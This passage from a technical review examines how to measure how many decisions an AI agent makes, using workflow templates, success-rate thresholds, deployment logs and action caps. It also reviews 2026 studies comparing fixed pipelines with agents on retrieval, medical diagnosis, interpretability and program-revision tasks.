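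where $P$ is the share of rater pairs that agree and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how common each rating is. Across all attributes, kappa was 0.64. The low value for actions looks bad, but it may exaggerate the problem. Eight of the ten applications got the same rating, so raters would often agree by chance. If the individual ratings had the same spread as the consensus, the raters agreed on about 78% of pairs for actions and 80% for orchestration.

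Cihon and colleagues found actions hard to rate because developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks. Inspection also misses behaviour that emerges only when the system runs. The human-in-the-loop setting doesn't distinguish an agent that needs approval after several searches from one that needs it after every mouse click.

### Six thousand workflow templates

Inspection is easier to automate when every design has the same format. The n8n platform lets users build automations by connecting ready-made steps, such as reading an email or calling a model. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, analysed 6,003 public n8n templates that use LLMs. Each template is a file that lists the steps, their settings and the connections between them. The researchers used software to follow the connections from every model call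 for up to six steps and check whether the output could reach an external action, such as sending a message.

| Category | What lies between the model and the external action | Templates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-gated automation | Code, such as a condition or a format check | 2,509 | 41.8% |
| Automated action | No check or approval | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| Low autonomy | No external action found | 1,363 | 22.7% |
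| Human-gated | A person's approval | 167 | 2.8% |
| Unresolved | No model call that the software could trace | 372 | 6.2% |

A template counts as human-gated if any of its paths includes human approval, so fewer than 2.8% of templates may require approval on every path. The software also searched for explicit signs, such as the phrase "wait for approval", and could have missed approvals that the designers described differently.

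These categories measure what the model's output can affect and who checks it, but they give little information about what the model chooses. A template that summarizes the news every morning and posts the summary to a chat channel counts as automated action, even though its designer fixed every step. An agent that plans its own research but only displays an answer could count as having low autonomy.

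The tools connected to a model are a better clue to its choices. Tang and colleagues found 8,849 configurations of AI components, of which 37% consisted of a chat model alone. Three combinations that include tools made up another 19%. A model without tools can't choose one, but a model with tools connected may still not use them.

Branches in a template are also weak evidence that the model makes choices. Only 23% of the templates are strict linear chains, but code may pick the branch in the others. In one template, a model extracts the supplier and the amounts from a scanned invoice. Code then looks for duplicates, compares the invoice with a database and decides what happens next. The model could change the branch by misreading an amount, but it isn't prompted to choose one.

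Tang and colleagues say they studied designs and didn't measure autonomy during runs. Their sample may also overrepresent tutorials and demonstrations compared with the workflows people use privately.

### Task complexity measures capability

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* takes the opposite approach and measures autonomy entirely from runs. Software groups the low-level actions in each trace, such as clicks, into a hierarchy of meaningful steps. A task's complexity $k$ is the number of steps at the finest level. If $SR(k)$ is the agent's success rate on tasks of complexity $k$, and $H$ is the success rate the user requires, then

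$$\text{Autonomy} = \max\{k \mid SR(k) \ge H\}.$$

Suppose the council requires an 80% success rate, and its agent performs as follows.

| Complexity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 96% | 91% | 84% | 72% | 58% |

The agent's autonomy is 3, but would be 4 if the council accepted 70%. The formula also assumes that success falls steadily as complexity rises. If the agent succeeded on 82% of tasks at complexity 5, its autonomy would be 5, even though it still fell short at complexity 4.

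The paper accurately calls the result a "capability boundary". If the council switched to a better model and kept the code and prompts, the score could rise from 3 to 5 even though the model would have no more choices to make. The twenty-step nightly script would score 20 if it worked reliably. An agent that made all twelve choices in the bus-fare briefing but never reached 80% would have no score.

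The measure helps users decide what to delegate. In the paper's example, an agent falls below an 80% threshold on implementing a whole machine-learning algorithm, so the user should split the job into simpler parts. But step counts are only a rough guide to difficulty. When a language model compared tasks at adjacent levels, it rated the one with more steps as more complex 82.6% of the time.

### How long deployed agents work

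Anthropic's February 2026 study measured agents that people were already using. For Claude Code, it had access to whole sessions and measured the length of each turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. For customers' own agents, it could examine only individual tool calls, of which it sampled 998,481.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median Claude Code turn | About 45 seconds |
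| Turn length at the 99.9th percentile | From under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026 |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% for newer users, over 40% for users with 750 sessions |
| Turns that users interrupted | 5% for newer users, about 9% for experienced ones |
| Customers' tool calls with apparent human involvement | 73% |
| Customers' tool calls that appeared irreversible | 0.8% |

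The near-doubling in length therefore applies to the longest one in a thousand turns. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain the change, because the increase was smooth across model releases.

Turn length depends on several things. If Claude works for 40 minutes without interruption, the user may have assigned a big job, or may trust the agent enough to approve everything automatically. The model may have chosen to keep investigating instead of asking a question. Or it may have made two choices and spent the rest of the time waiting for a test program to finish. A faster model would shorten the turn while making just as many choices. Some long turns are a sign of trouble, since 17% of the interruptions occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

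Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy, a term it uses informally to mean independence from both human direction and human oversight. It had Claude rate the autonomy of individual tool calls from 1 to 10. Sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 and routine checks on computer systems averaged 8.0, although a simple script could do either job. These ratings seem to depend heavily on whether a person is involved.

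Anthropic's follow-up study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), comes much closer to measuring autonomy over procedure. A model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, listed the meaningful decisions in each, and attributed every decision to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

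Claude took more actions per prompt as it made more of the decisions, but the increase was not proportional. It took about 8 when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made over 80% of the planning decisions itself.

The study divides every decision between the user and Claude. Scoring the twelve points also requires a column for the designer, because the harness or its standing instructions may have determined a choice that looks like Claude's in the transcript. Someone who reads only the transcript can also easily miss options that nobody mentioned.

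### When the cap makes the decision

A model that is free to decide when to stop may still base that decision on its action limit. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool, a limit of eight actions, and questions that required two facts. In some runs the tool broke and returned irrelevant paragraphs. The experimenters also asked the models whether each result was useful, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the question couldn't affect the run.

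The models called a broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Stopping to answer would often have produced a correct answer. When the harness made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer at that point, it was right on 114 of 284 questions, but without being made to answer, it answered only one of them.

Three small models answered more often when the prompt stated the budget, but mostly with their last action. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget, the answers moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The designer's budget largely determined when the models stopped, though someone who read the code would credit the models with that decision.

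Zhang and colleagues tested the role of evidence by comparing runs at the same step:

$$\Delta = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all results useless}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{latest useless, an earlier one useful}).$$

$\Delta$ is zero for an agent that stops after a set number of steps and positive for one that stops because useless results have accumulated. Four open-weight models scored between −0.11 and −0.02 when left to decide for themselves whether to stop. They were somewhat more likely to answer if they had found something useful earlier, but a growing run of useless results did not make them stop.

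The experimenters then changed the harness so that after five useless results in a row, the model could only answer. For the same four models, $\Delta$ rose to between 0.33 and 0.37, and they answered more questions correctly. Stopping followed the evidence much more closely, but the designer's rule was making the decision. Someone who scored only the runs could therefore conclude that the models had gained autonomy when they had lost some.

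Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception. Without any rule, its decisions to stop followed the evidence to some extent, but it still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the rule would have stopped it.

### Scoring the twelve points from both

The scoring sheet for the twelve decision points can combine inspection with runs:

1. Read the code and find what determines each choice. Mark it "designer" or "model", leave it blank if there is only one option, and note any caps.
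2. Read the prompts and tool descriptions, and change "model" to "designer" wherever they prescribe the choice.
3. Have at least two people do this independently, then measure their agreement and discuss the differences.
4. Run the system on tasks that call for different decisions, several times each. Repeat some of them with the caps doubled.
5. Mark a permitted choice as exercised if it changes with the task or the evidence by more than it changes between identical runs. Use the replaced-result test to check doubtful cases.

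Suppose three raters score the open bus-fare briefing after someone adds a longer prompt. They all mark six points "model" and four "designer". They split two to one on the other two points, with the majority choosing "model" on one and "designer" on the other. Pairs of ratings agree 89% of the time, against 51% expected by chance, so kappa is 0.77. The two disputed points deserve more attention than the overall figure, because the raters may need a written rule for cases like the invoice template. For example, the rule could credit the model only if its output selects an option, and not if code derives the option from a fact the model extracted.

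The choice of tasks matters because a model that makes the same decision every time may have had no reason to change it. For the bus-fare system, one task could require a single ridership figure, another a comparison of two cities, and a third information that the archives barely cover. The table shows how many searches three agents make in three runs each. All three agents may search up to forty times.

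| Agent | Single figure | Two cities | Scarce evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Erratic | 2, 5, 3 | 4, 2, 5 | 3, 5, 2 |
| Responsive | 1, 2, 1 | 4, 5, 4 | 7, 6, 7 |

The erratic agent's searches vary, but hardly at all with the task. A scorer can measure this by the share of the variation that lies between tasks:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_t n_t(\bar{x}_t - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_t \sum_r (x_{tr} - \bar{x})^2},$$

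where $x_{tr}$ is the number of searches in run $r$ of task $t$, $n_t$ is the number of runs of that task, $\bar{x}_t$ is their average and $\bar{x}$ is the average over all runs. The share is 0.02 for the erratic agent and 0.96 for the responsive one. It has no value for the habitual agent, whose searches never vary. With only nine runs, chance alone would produce a share of about 0.25 on average, so a real test needs more tasks and more repetitions.

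If a choice isn't numeric, such as which tool to call, we have to compare the actions themselves. In Yagubyan's repeated runs, 60% of the first differences between two runs occurred in the first two steps. Once two runs differ, the model is working from different results, so comparing the seventh call in one run with the seventh in the other reveals little. *GraphACM* (2026) therefore merges equivalent situations from repeated runs and compares only the actions the agent took from the same situation.

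Suppose we apply the whole procedure to the original open briefing, which permits all twelve choices. The searcher always uses the transport archive and asks for ten documents, even when the evidence is in newspapers. The agents stop later whenever the cap rises. They always work in the order searcher, analyst, writer, and the writer always uses the same headings.

| Group | Permitted | Exercised |
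|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Tools | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Coordination | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Content | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| **Total** | **12 of 12** | **7 of 12** |

The 12 describes the design, while the 7 applies only to this model on these tasks. If the council's developers replace the model but keep the same code and prompts, the first column still holds and they only need to repeat the runs.

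## Do systems that make more of their own choices do better work?

Giving a model more choices sometimes improves its work, sometimes makes it worse, and usually costs more. Six experiments from 2026 compared systems that differ in how much the model decides. The effect of who makes the choices is hard to isolate, because a system that chooses for itself usually also runs longer, reads more text or has different tools, and any of these can change its score.

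### Turning a retrieval workflow into an agent

Chen, Razkenari and colleagues (2026), in *Is GraphRAG Needed?*, tested nine retrieval designs on questions about precision medicine. The collection describes about 129,000 entities, such as genes, drugs and diseases, and the correct answer to each question is one or more of them. Three of the designs, all using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, go from a fixed workflow to an agent:

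- In Scenario 6, code runs a fixed sequence. A model rewrites the question, a retriever fetches 20 documents, a model reranks them, and a model answers.
- In Scenario 7, the rewriter, retriever and reranker become tools. The agent chooses which to call, in what order and when to stop.
- In Scenario 8, the agent keeps only the retriever, and its prompt tells it to do any rewriting and ranking itself.

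| Design | First answer correct | Correct answer in the first five | Correct entities found in the first 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 6 | 62.4% | 80.7% | 78.6% |
| Scenario 7 | 65.1% | 81.7% | 78.4% |
| Scenario 8 | 68.8% | 84.4% | 77.5% |

The percentages fit a set of 109 questions, which would mean 68, 71 and 75 correct first answers. A gain of seven questions is small compared with the effect of minor changes to the harness. Chen and colleagues removed duplicate documents from the Scenario 8 agent's context, which took no choices away from the model, and its score fell from 75 to 69. Turning on the model's extended thinking also lowered the score, to 63.0%.

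The three designs also don't form a simple scale from fewer choices to more. The Scenario 7 agent chooses among three tools, while the Scenario 8 agent has only one. The Scenario 8 prompt fixes the number of documents per search and lists the steps in order, from analysing the question to ranking the results. A model already writes the query in the fixed workflow, so the Scenario 8 agent mainly gains the choice of whether to search again, and with what words.

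On average, the agent made 4.2 searches, took 27 seconds and used 237,000 tokens per question. The paper gives no token count for the Scenario 6 workflow, but another of its fixed designs, which searches both documents and a graph of relations, used 49,100 tokens.

### Which choices helped in ordinary RAG?

Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, compared an agent with a conventional pipeline one decision at a time. In the pipeline, a router compares each question with sample questions to decide whether to retrieve anything. GPT-4o then rewrites the question as a passage that might answer it, and a small trained model reranks the results. The agent has a single retrieval tool and up to three turns. It decides whether to search, how to word the query and whether to search again.

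The scores below are out of 100. The row for the decision to retrieve uses F1, which combines precision (the share of the system's searches that were appropriate) with recall (the share of questions needing a search that got one). The other rows use a measure that is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the list.

| Decision | Data | Pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to retrieve | Finance questions | 95.7 | 98.8 |
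| Whether to retrieve | English grammar forum | 96.6 | 99.8 |
| Whether to retrieve | Fact-checking (FEVER) | 87.9 | 64.6 |
| How to word the query | Average of four datasets | 52.8 | 55.6 |
| How to refine the results | Average of two datasets | 49.5 | 43.9 |

The agent made excellent decisions about when to retrieve on finance and grammar, where it is clear which questions belong, but poor ones on fact-checking. Ferrazzi and colleagues attribute the poor result to the agent often searching when it shouldn't. Their own figures imply the opposite. The agent's recall $R$ was 49.3, so it skipped retrieval for about half of the claims that needed it. With an F1 score $F$ of 64.6, its precision was

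$$P = \frac{F R}{2R - F} = \frac{64.6 \times 49.3}{98.6 - 64.6} \approx 94.$$

The agent was nearly always right to search when it did. Its mistake was probably to rely on facts it had learned in training.

Most of the agent's advantage in query wording came from Natural Questions, whose questions can be about anything. The agent scored 51.7 there and the pipeline scored 43.9. On finance, both systems did slightly worse than a baseline that sent the user's question unchanged.

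The comparison of refinement is less fair because only the pipeline had a reranker. The agent could improve its results only by searching again. It did so about 10% of the time, and on average 53% of the documents stayed the same. The agent's lower score is therefore partly due to its tools.

Ferrazzi and colleagues also ran the agent and the pipeline on four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 and had a judge model grade their complete answers to the finance questions. The agent did better with the smallest model (58.4% of answers judged correct, against 51.4% for the pipeline), and the pipeline did better with the largest (95.5% against 91.8%). Across the models they timed, the agent used 2.7 times as many input tokens as the pipeline on finance and 3.6 times as many on grammar, and took 1.4 to 1.5 times as long.

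### Separating the loop from the search

An agent differs from a fixed pipeline in at least two ways. It works over many turns, and it finds its own evidence. Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) added a third condition in *Synthetic Hospital* to separate these two differences. Their benchmark has 1,268 invented patients, whose correct diagnoses are known because the researchers built the records from medical teaching material.

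They tested GPT 5.3, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Scout on the same 100 patients in three conditions:

- A single prompt contains the relevant parts of the patient's chart, and the model answers once.
- An agent gets the same material, but works in a loop with 13 tools and up to 40 actions.
- An agent gets only the patient's identifier, and has to find the evidence with the same tools and limit.

If the scores in these conditions are $M_{\text{full}}$, $A_{\text{full}}$ and $A_{\text{self}}$, then

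$$\text{loop effect} = A_{\text{full}} - M_{\text{full}}, \qquad \text{self-retrieval effect} = A_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{full}}.$$

The two effects add up to $A_{\text{self}} - M_{\text{full}}$, the difference in score between an agent that finds its own evidence and a model that gets the evidence in one prompt. The table shows both effects, calculated from the published scores, where 1 is perfect.

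| Task | Model | Single prompt | Agent with chart | Agent finds evidence | Loop effect | Self-retrieval effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | GPT 5.3 | 0.705 | 0.661 | 0.841 | −0.044 | +0.180 | +0.136 |
| Diagnosis | Mistral Large | 0.669 | 0.628 | 0.810 | −0.041 | +0.182 | +0.141 |
| Diagnosis | Llama 4 Scout | 0.554 | 0.794 | 0.894 | +0.240 | +0.100 | +0.340 |
| Chart summary | GPT 5.3 | 0.342 | 0.196 | 0.142 | −0.146 | −0.054 | −0.200 |
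| Chart summary | Mistral Large | 0.260 | 0.186 | 0.142 | −0.074 | −0.044 | −0.118 |
| Chart summary | Llama 4 Scout | 0.255 | 0.116 | 0.092 | −0.139 | −0.024 | −0.163 |
| Finding evidence | GPT 5.3 | 0.826 | 0.668 | 0.674 | −0.158 | +0.006 | −0.152 |
| Finding evidence | Mistral Large | 0.820 | 0.654 | 0.796 | −0.166 | +0.142 | −0.024 |
| Finding evidence | Llama 4 Scout | 0.737 | 0.549 | 0.525 | −0.188 | −0.024 | −0.212 |
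| Reason for a scan | GPT 5.3 | 0.519 | 0.505 | 0.521 | −0.014 | +0.016 | +0.002 |
| Reason for a scan | Mistral Large | 0.438 | 0.422 | 0.417 | −0.016 | −0.005 | −0.021 |
| Reason for a scan | Llama 4 Scout | 0.400 | 0.164 | 0.202 | −0.236 | +0.038 | −0.198 |

Diagnosis is the only task on which the agent that found its own evidence clearly did better. The model has to list the patient's diagnoses across several visits, so the evidence is scattered. The loop lowered GPT 5.3's score by 0.044, but finding its own evidence raised it by 0.180. Both changes raised Llama 4 Scout's score.

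On chart summaries, both effects were negative for every model. When the task was to rank the most relevant sections of the chart, the loop lowered scores by 0.158 to 0.188, and only Mistral Large regained much of that by doing its own searches. The last task was to work out what question a doctor wanted a scan to answer. The two effects almost cancelled out for GPT 5.3 on this task, while Llama 4 Scout lost about half its score.

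The loop effect includes technical failures, because Park and colleagues scored any run without a readable answer as zero. If 59% of Llama 4 Scout's runs on the scan task had failed this way, that would explain the whole loop effect, even if its other answers were as good as before. Failed runs used an average of 145,000 input tokens, compared with 60,000 for successful ones.

In the self-retrieval comparison, both agents had the same 13 tools, so both were free to search. They differed in whether they started with a prepared chart. The positive effect on diagnosis means the models did better without the chart, which is not quite the same as doing better because they had more choices.

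A fourth condition would help, in which a model gets the evidence an agent found in one single prompt. If GPT 5.3 still scored about 0.84 on diagnosis, the gain would come from the choice of evidence. If its score dropped to about 0.70, working in a loop would matter more. The tools may also account for much of the gain, since Llama 4 Scout had the lowest diagnosis score of the three models with a single prompt and the highest when it used the tools to find its own evidence.

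### An agent that designs its own experiments

The agents in the retrieval studies chose what to read. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), an agent chose which experiments to run in order to explain circuits, which are sets of components inside a language model that together carry out a task, such as working out which of two people in a sentence receives a gift.

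Two systems used Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the role of each component in six circuits. In the one-shot system, code ran a standard set of tests on ten prompts, and the model explained the results in a single pass. The other system, an agent, started with some of the same results but chose its own tests, wrote new prompts for them and decided when it had enough evidence. It averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per analysis.

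A second model, GPT-5, checked whether each explanation matched the one human researchers had published. The agent did about as well as the one-shot system, although it made many more choices and ran several times as many rounds.

However, this test could easily miss an improvement, because both systems could get some answers right without good experiments. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about one of the circuits without giving it any experimental results, it listed the components and their roles from memory. But both systems did use the evidence to some extent, since their scores fell sharply when the researchers scrambled most of it.

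The published explanations can also be wrong or incomplete. In one circuit, researchers had described a component as attending to the previous token. On 150 other texts, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that discovered this would lose marks for disagreeing with the published answer.

Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a measure that doesn't need human explanations. They swapped the weights of two components and recorded how much the model's output changed. If two components do the same job, swapping them should change the output little, so a good explanation should group them together. By this measure, the agent's groups were better on average for two circuits and the one-shot system's were better for three. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

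### More records without an answer key

*Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction* (Zhang, Chen and Feng, 2026) compared a fixed workflow with two agents on up to 50 machine-learning papers. Each system had to list the datasets mentioned in each paper, up to five per paper. All three systems used the same model, openPangu-Embedded-7B, and each ran once.

| System | Dataset records | Papers with a record | Records with a link |
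|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 158 | 42 | 19.0% |
| Agent with rule-based checks | 165 | 43 | 16.4% |
| Agent with added model-based checks | 168 | 43 | 18.5% |

Nobody had made a complete list of the correct datasets, so more records could mean better coverage or more mistakes. The agent with rule-based checks returned only seven more records than the workflow, but their outputs differed by more than that. They shared 136 records, while 22 appeared only in the workflow's output and 29 only in the agent's. Suppose 70% of the workflow's 22 extra records were correct, but only half of the agent's 29. Each system would then have found about 15 correct datasets that the other missed, and the agent's lead would disappear.

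The agents had little autonomy over procedure because their code fixed the main steps: reading the paper, extracting its details, listing its datasets and describing each one. In the agent with rule-based checks, a rule scored each result and triggered up to two retries if the score was too low. The rule treated an empty list as a sign of failure, so the agent searched a paper about decision theory three times without finding any datasets, although the paper may not have used any.

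Zhang and colleagues also designed an agent that chooses among twelve tools as it goes, which would be a much better test of choice, but they did not report results for it. They mostly measured the effect of checking and retrying, which made the process easier to inspect but much longer. The workflow's log had 7,084 lines, while the two agents' shared log had 50,189.

### Keep the plan, edit it or replace it?

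Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ControlScope*, came closest to changing only the choices. They had a model write a program for a task, paused the program partway through, and let a reviewer using the same model decide what to do next. Every reviewer saw the same record of the run, but had one of three sets of options:

- KEEP continues the program as written.
- ARG can also change the arguments of the next tool call, such as which file to open.
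- FULL can do either of these, or replace the rest of the program.

A model wrote the original program, so KEEP is not a workflow written by a designer. The experiment varies how much the model can revise its decisions while a program is running. In all three conditions, the model can write a new program when the current one ends.

The table gives the number of tasks completed. The "fast" reviewer answers directly, while the "reasoning" reviewer generates extended reasoning first. A range means that Ning and colleagues repeated the test.

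| Tasks | Reviewer | KEEP | ARG | FULL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 file tasks | Reasoning | 13 | 13–14 | 15–16 |
| 20 file tasks | Fast | 13 | 11–13 | 10–13 |
| 87 simulated household tasks | Either | 85 | 86 | 87 |
| 134 other household tasks | Fast | 134 | 134 | 127 |
| 585 tasks in simulated apps | Fast | 414 | 413 | 416 |

With a reasoning reviewer, the option to replace the program raised the number of file tasks solved by two or three out of 20. With a fast reviewer, it made no difference or made results worse. On the app tasks, FULL solved only two more tasks than KEEP, even though each replacement brought a new allowance of 250 tool requests.

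The losses are informative because FULL includes every option that KEEP has. If $V(a)$ is the chance of success after option $a$, then

$$\max_{a \in \text{FULL}} V(a) \ge \max_{a \in \text{KEEP}} V(a).$$

A reviewer that always chose the best option could never do worse with more options. FULL must therefore have lost the seven household tasks through poor choices, errors in making the changes, or chance.

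In one file task, the agent had to pick out certain students from 150 records within 100 tool calls. The original program read the files one at a time and ran out of calls. A replacement that read files in batches, starting from the same point in the same run, completed the task after 28 calls in total. Changing one argument would not have been enough on this task. On a related task, though, the ARG reviewer expanded a list of files from 2 to 75 and finished in 11 calls, while the FULL reviewer, which could have made the same change, left the program alone and took 25.

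A reviewer can also replace a program of its own that would have worked. In two failed runs of a task about sorting files by date, the FULL reviewer kept replacing the program. Ning and colleagues later let each replacement run without further interference and found that 49 of 71 would have completed the task in one run, and 46 of 62 in the other.

Stopping the reviewer from revising its earlier decisions was not a general solution. When Ning and colleagues kept only the first change in each of 23 runs from two of the file-task tests, they lost three successes and gained none. In another test, they protected each new program for five tool calls, which cut the model's output by 19.4% but lost one success in 20.

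On the 87 household tasks, the reasoning reviewer with FULL options completed two more tasks than KEEP, but the system produced 29.7 times as many output tokens. It took fewer actions in the simulated houses, 1,124 instead of 1,336. FULL would therefore make more sense where saving actions matters more than saving tokens.

### Computation, context and tools

Systems that make more choices usually use more computation, so a fair test would give the fixed system the same amount. One comparison by Chen and colleagues comes close to this. They had the Scenario 8 agent write several queries at once instead of writing each query after reading the last results. With duplicates removed in both versions, the batch version got 68 first answers right using 197,000 tokens per question, and the one-at-a-time version got 69 using 192,000. Choosing each query based on the last results therefore seems to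 have added little on these questions. Some of the agent's lead over the fixed workflow may come from searching more.

Searching more can also make answers worse, even when the agent chooses its searches well, because everything it finds goes into its context. When Chen and colleagues made each search return only new documents, the agent that wrote one query at a time had 87 documents in its context when it answered, and the batch version had 219. The batch version found more of the correct entities (94.4%, compared with 86.0%) but got fewer first answers right (59, compared with 66).

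Improving the documents a system searches can help as much as giving it more autonomy. In one of Chen and colleagues' simplest designs, code searches once and the model answers, but each document also lists the entities related to the one it describes. This design got 76 first answers right, one more than the best agent, whose documents had no such lists. Better prompts can help too. In a pilot by Park and colleagues, GPT 5.3 scored 0.320 on chart summaries with a plain prompt and 0.411 with one that added standard medical terms for what was in the chart, a gain more than half the size of the loop effect on the same task.

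The student-records task in *ControlScope* is the best evidence that choice itself helped, because the runs were identical until the model replaced its program. The diagnosis results in *Synthetic Hospital* are also promising, since all three models improved a lot. In both tasks, the model could discover something useful during the run. In *ControlScope* it was a faster way to read the files, and in *Synthetic Hospital* it was evidence scattered across several visits. When the useful evidence already fits in one prompt, an agent has less to gain from searching and can still do worse because it works in a loop.

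### Would stronger models change the results?

The best models of late 2026 are more capable than any that these studies tested. Better models might avoid several of the failures, such as unreadable answers after a long run, skipped searches on claims that needed checking, and repeated rewrites of a program that would have worked as it was. *ControlScope* offers some support for this, since the same model made better use of its freedom when it reasoned for longer. In A-RAG's tests, too, the stronger of two models gained more from running its own searches.

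But more capable models did not always lose less from working in a loop. On the scan task in *Synthetic Hospital*, GPT 5.3 lost almost nothing, while Llama 4 Scout lost more than half its score. On chart summaries, however, GPT 5.3 lost about twice as much as Mistral Large. When Ferrazzi and colleagues tested complete answers, the agent trailed the pipeline by about as much with the largest Qwen3 model as with the one an eighth of its size.

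The extra cost is more likely to last, because a loop normally resends earlier messages and results to the model at every step. A stronger model may need fewer steps, and providers may charge less for repeated text, but a single prompt avoids the repetition.

The interpretability test could become less informative with newer models, which are more likely to have learned the published explanations in training. Both systems could then score well without running useful experiments. A better test would use circuits with no published explanation.
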